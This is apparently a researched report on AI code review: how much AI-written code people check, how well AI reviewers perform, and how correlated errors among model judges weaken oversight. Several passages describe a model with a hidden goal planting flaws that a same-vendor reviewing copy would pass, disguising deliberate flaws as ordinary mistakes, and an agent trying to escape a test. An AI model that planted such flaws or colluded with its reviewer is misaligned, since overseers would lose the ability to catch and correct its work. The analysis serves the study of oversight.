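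The usual signs of trouble changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

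These measures are even weaker evidence of the quality of review. A lenient reviewer keeps the merge rate high, and nobody reverts a change until somebody notices a fault in it. The revert rate could therefore stay flat because the code was sound or because people were missing more of its faults. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all work, though the data don't show whether they repaired old faults or new ones. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending for it, so most firms have probably not gone as far in using it.

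### How much AI-written code people look at

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote. About 61 per cent had no recorded review, and 23 per cent had reviews only from other agents. People visibly took part in the remaining 16 per cent, but some of those people were steering the agent rather than checking its code.

People pay more attention at organisations with more at stake. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors suitably, so it probably reflects who uses AI most heavily. For the group the paper calls fleet operators,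 the human review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

The changes that get less scrutiny aren't always the safest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI in the open-source projects it examined were closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little stake in the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

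When people do review AI-written code, they may check it more closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. Research by He and colleagues found no extra rounds but about 9 per cent more human comments.

Code review leaves a record that researchers can count, but records of log searches and security alerts mostly stay inside companies, so it is much less clear how much of the searching and alert handling AI does alone. In July 2026, Hugging Face's monitoring used a language model to separate real warnings from false alarms, and in that case it worked.

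### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer can read every change, at any hour, without getting tired. Some checks, such as scanning a model's weights for triggers, are hardly possible without AI. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The AI found one problem that could mean a paper's core data were wrong, and a scientist wrote that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code" to find it. Another scientist, who had not read all the code, thought the AI was right about a fault but could not be certain. The second comment shows that checking a thorough reviewer takes the same work the reviewer was meant to save.

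*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. It tested Claude 5.5 models on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. Of 232 reviews that rejected a change, 216 included a reproduction, either an input and its output or a command and its result. A person can rerun a reproduction without trusting the reviewer. An approval offers nothing similar to rerun, so a false approval is much harder to catch than a false objection.

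The gains from AI checking can be large. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then had each model revise its own drafts and the other's. The reviewing model could not run the code.

| Who wrote the draft | No review | Claude reviewed it | GPT-5.5 reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |
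| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably, so even a reviewer from the same vendor can help. But when GPT-5.5 revised Claude's drafts, it fixed 3 programs and broke 13 that had worked. A weaker reviewer can do harm if nobody checks its corrections.

AI reviewers also find many security flaws. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to look for vulnerabilities in 89 programs they had written, all with mathematically proven flaws. The models flagged 70 of the 89. The test included no programs without flaws, so it doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms.

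AI review tools look less impressive in everyday use. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), 12 of 13 tools had an average signal ratio below 60 per cent. The ratio measures how much of a tool's commentary was useful. Projects merged 45 per cent of the pull requests reviewed only by AI, compared with 68 per cent of those reviewed only by people. That gap may partly be because people chose to review the changes they thought worth their time.

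A reviewer also has to know what the code should do. In the small experiments of *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on how far a reader could infer the intended behaviour from the code. One function used the wrong interpolation method. In all five runs, the reviewer missed this, commented on sorting and declared the implementation correct. Keeper's skin-tone rule was the same kind of fault. It was tidy and had its own test, and only the staff's instruction to keep every preference showed that it was wrong.

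### Why different models miss the same faults

Using several AI reviewers protects a customer less if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Shared errors also distort grading, because a model that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct when another model gives it.

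Accurate models agree often just by being right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the average probability that two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or about 81 per cent, of the questions. If these two agree on 90 per cent, κ is about 0.46. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated models, and 1 means complete agreement.

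Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because good models tend to resemble good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

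Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study used multiple-choice questions to measure similarity, and it can't show what causes the favouritism. But newer work on stronger models points the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

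n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4,

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation of their errors.

Adding more AI judges to a panel does little to improve its accuracy, because the judges often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Together, the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. AI reviewers of code might share fewer errors, since code has clearer right answers.

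### Three checkers that each miss 30 per cent

Suppose a company has three AI reviewers, each of which misses 30 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. Now suppose that half the risk comes from a shared cause. For half of the faults, the reviewers either all succeed or all fail, while for the other half their misses are independent. The share that gets past all three is then

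0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.027 ≈ 0.16,

or six times as much. If they always fail together, 30 per cent of faults get through, and the second and third reviewers add nothing.

In this simple model, the share of faults that all reviewers are bound to catch or miss together equals the correlation between any two reviewers' misses, so the measured correlations suggest what that share might be for real reviewers.

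| Correlation between misses | Faults that all three miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% |
| 0.42 (average between leading models from different companies) | 14% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.56 (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) | 18% |
| 1 | 30% |

The correlations of 0.42 and 0.56 come from Hossain and colleagues, who measured choices between two answers rather than code reviews, so those two rows are only a rough guide.

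Adding reviewers hardly helps when they tend to miss the same faults. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, going from three reviewers to ten lowers the share of missed faults only from 16 to 15 per cent. Extra reviewers also cost more and raise more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound changes, at least one of three independent reviewers will object to about 14 per cent of them.

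A company can plant faults to measure how often its own reviewers miss the same ones. Out of 100 planted faults, all three reviewers would miss about three if their misses were independent and about 16 if half the risk were shared. But this works only for the kinds of fault that someone thinks to plant.

### Same-vendor reviewers and a rival's model

The faults in the example are accidents. If a model has a hidden goal and plants a flaw to serve it, a copy reviewing the work has the same weights and probably the same goal. The reviewing copy might catch 70 per cent of ordinary bugs and still pass nearly every planted flaw. A long record of good reviews would not reveal this, because the record consists of faults the model had no reason to hide. If the company's leaders gave the model a secret loyalty, they would control both the writer and the reviewer. A reviewing copy could still report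 the flaw, for instance if the goal depended on a trigger present only during the writing, but a customer shouldn't count on that.

AI reviewers from the same vendor may also be lenient without any hidden goal. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that models judge the same action less harshly when it appears to be their own. The effect is strongest when the action is incorrect code or harmful computer use. A reviewer that starts a new session, without the conversation in which the code was written, may avoid some of this bias.

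Hiding which model produced the work should help too. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story requirements that models had picked from a common list, so that writing style could not reveal who had made each set. The models no longer favoured their own choices when the sets were unlabelled, but they gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had produced them. In ordinary text and code, though, style can still reveal which model wrote the work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own work more strongly when they recognised it, especially on programming tasks.

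A rival's model is better suited to the takeover argument, since it would not share a goal that one company had trained into its own product. It helps much less with shared blind spots. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. The correlation between leading models and small open models was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate. Adding five of them to a group of six leading models doubled the number of independent judges the group was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

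Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared pairs of reviews using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models. The evidence is also weak, because none of the records of Claude's reviews include the original output, and Song had to discard one batch.

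Models from different companies also tend to write the same flaws. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that three models given identical tasks made the same types of security mistake in the same places. For example, scripts that watched a folder for changes could let an attacker reach files outside it. A deliberate flaw of this type would look like an ordinary mistake, so even a rival company's model that flagged it would have no reason to suspect intent.

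### People's attention and skill

An AI's verdict can also change how carefully people look. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Those approvals might have followed a careful reading or a glance. If people were less careful, the AI's approval might be the reason, or they might have had too much to read. But AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging, which doesn't suggest that people approved everything without checking it.

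He and colleagues cite older research on automation, which found that people come to rely too much on machines when they can't keep up with what they supervise. They also cite a field experiment in which knowledge workers did worse with AI on tasks beyond its abilities. Those workers were doing the tasks rather than reviewing them, but the danger is similar because an AI's answer can mislead most where the AI is weakest.

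A direct test would give reviewers the same faulty changes, half of them with a mistaken AI approval attached. If people caught 60 per cent of the faults unaided and 45 per cent after the approval, about 170 reviews in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference, by the formula applied earlier to the ChatGPT update of October 2026. Any large software company could run it on its own staff.

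Loss of skill would take longer to show. Developers learn how a program works partly by reviewing code, so companies that hand review to AI may end up with fewer people who can judge an AI's warning. The evidence for this is still thin, and He and colleagues cite a conceptual framework rather than an experiment. But restoring human review would be hard even if those skills survived. To comment on 39 per cent of pull requests again at the new volume, the company's reviewers would have to comment on nearly twice as many as they do now.

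### Which steps AI checking helps

AI checking changes recognition more than it changes the other three steps from exposure to response. Suppose that a person who comments on a change catches 70 per cent of its faults, a person who approves it without comment catches none, and an AI reviewer catches half of the ordinary ones. If people and AI work independently, the company's data on the share of pull requests reviewed in each way imply that the proportion of ordinary faults caught rose from about 34 to 51 per cent. The proportion caught fell from about 27 to 15 per cent for faults that the AI reviewer never catches. The company would be better protected against accidents but worse protected against a flaw its AI systems shared, and its revert rate wouldn't reveal the weaker protection.

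Misuse may become harder for the public to discover, because software increasingly reads AI outputs before any person does. Little changes for a firm, which had the outputs in its records anyway. Grok's "white genocide" replies came to light because people who had asked about baseball read the whole answer. A program that queried Grok for a player's salary would have kept the number and discarded the rest, leaving journalists with fewer screenshots from users. Journalists can use AI to search leaked documents and verify any passage it finds, but they can't see what it left out.

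AI is already useful for attribution when there is a lot of evidence to sort, as Hugging Face found when it reconstructed the attack on its systems. It is less useful for establishing motive, as Neon's claim about Claude's intentions at Keeper showed. Someone still has to understand the system well enough to tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one.

Evaluators face the same trade-off as companies. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had too many transcripts to read without AI agents, even though the agents were often unreliable. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure how accurate AI judges are and which errors they share. Evaluators should also read what the AI flagged and a random sample of what it passed. If they read 200 of the passed transcripts and find no faults, they can be fairly confident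 that fewer than 1.5 per cent of those the AI passed contain a fault they would recognise. A sample of that size can reveal common faults, but would almost certainly miss one as rare as Claude's intrusions, which occurred in about one test run in 23,500.

Automatic checks can speed up the response, as when Anthropic's new monitor blocks an agent that tries to escape from a test. But they also make it harder to withdraw a model. If a company's main model and its AI reviewer came from the same vendor, taking the model out of service would also remove the reviewer. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI was reviewing 84 per cent of pull requests. If the company had withdrawn that AI, people would have had to take over those reviews when they had most reason to doubt the code.
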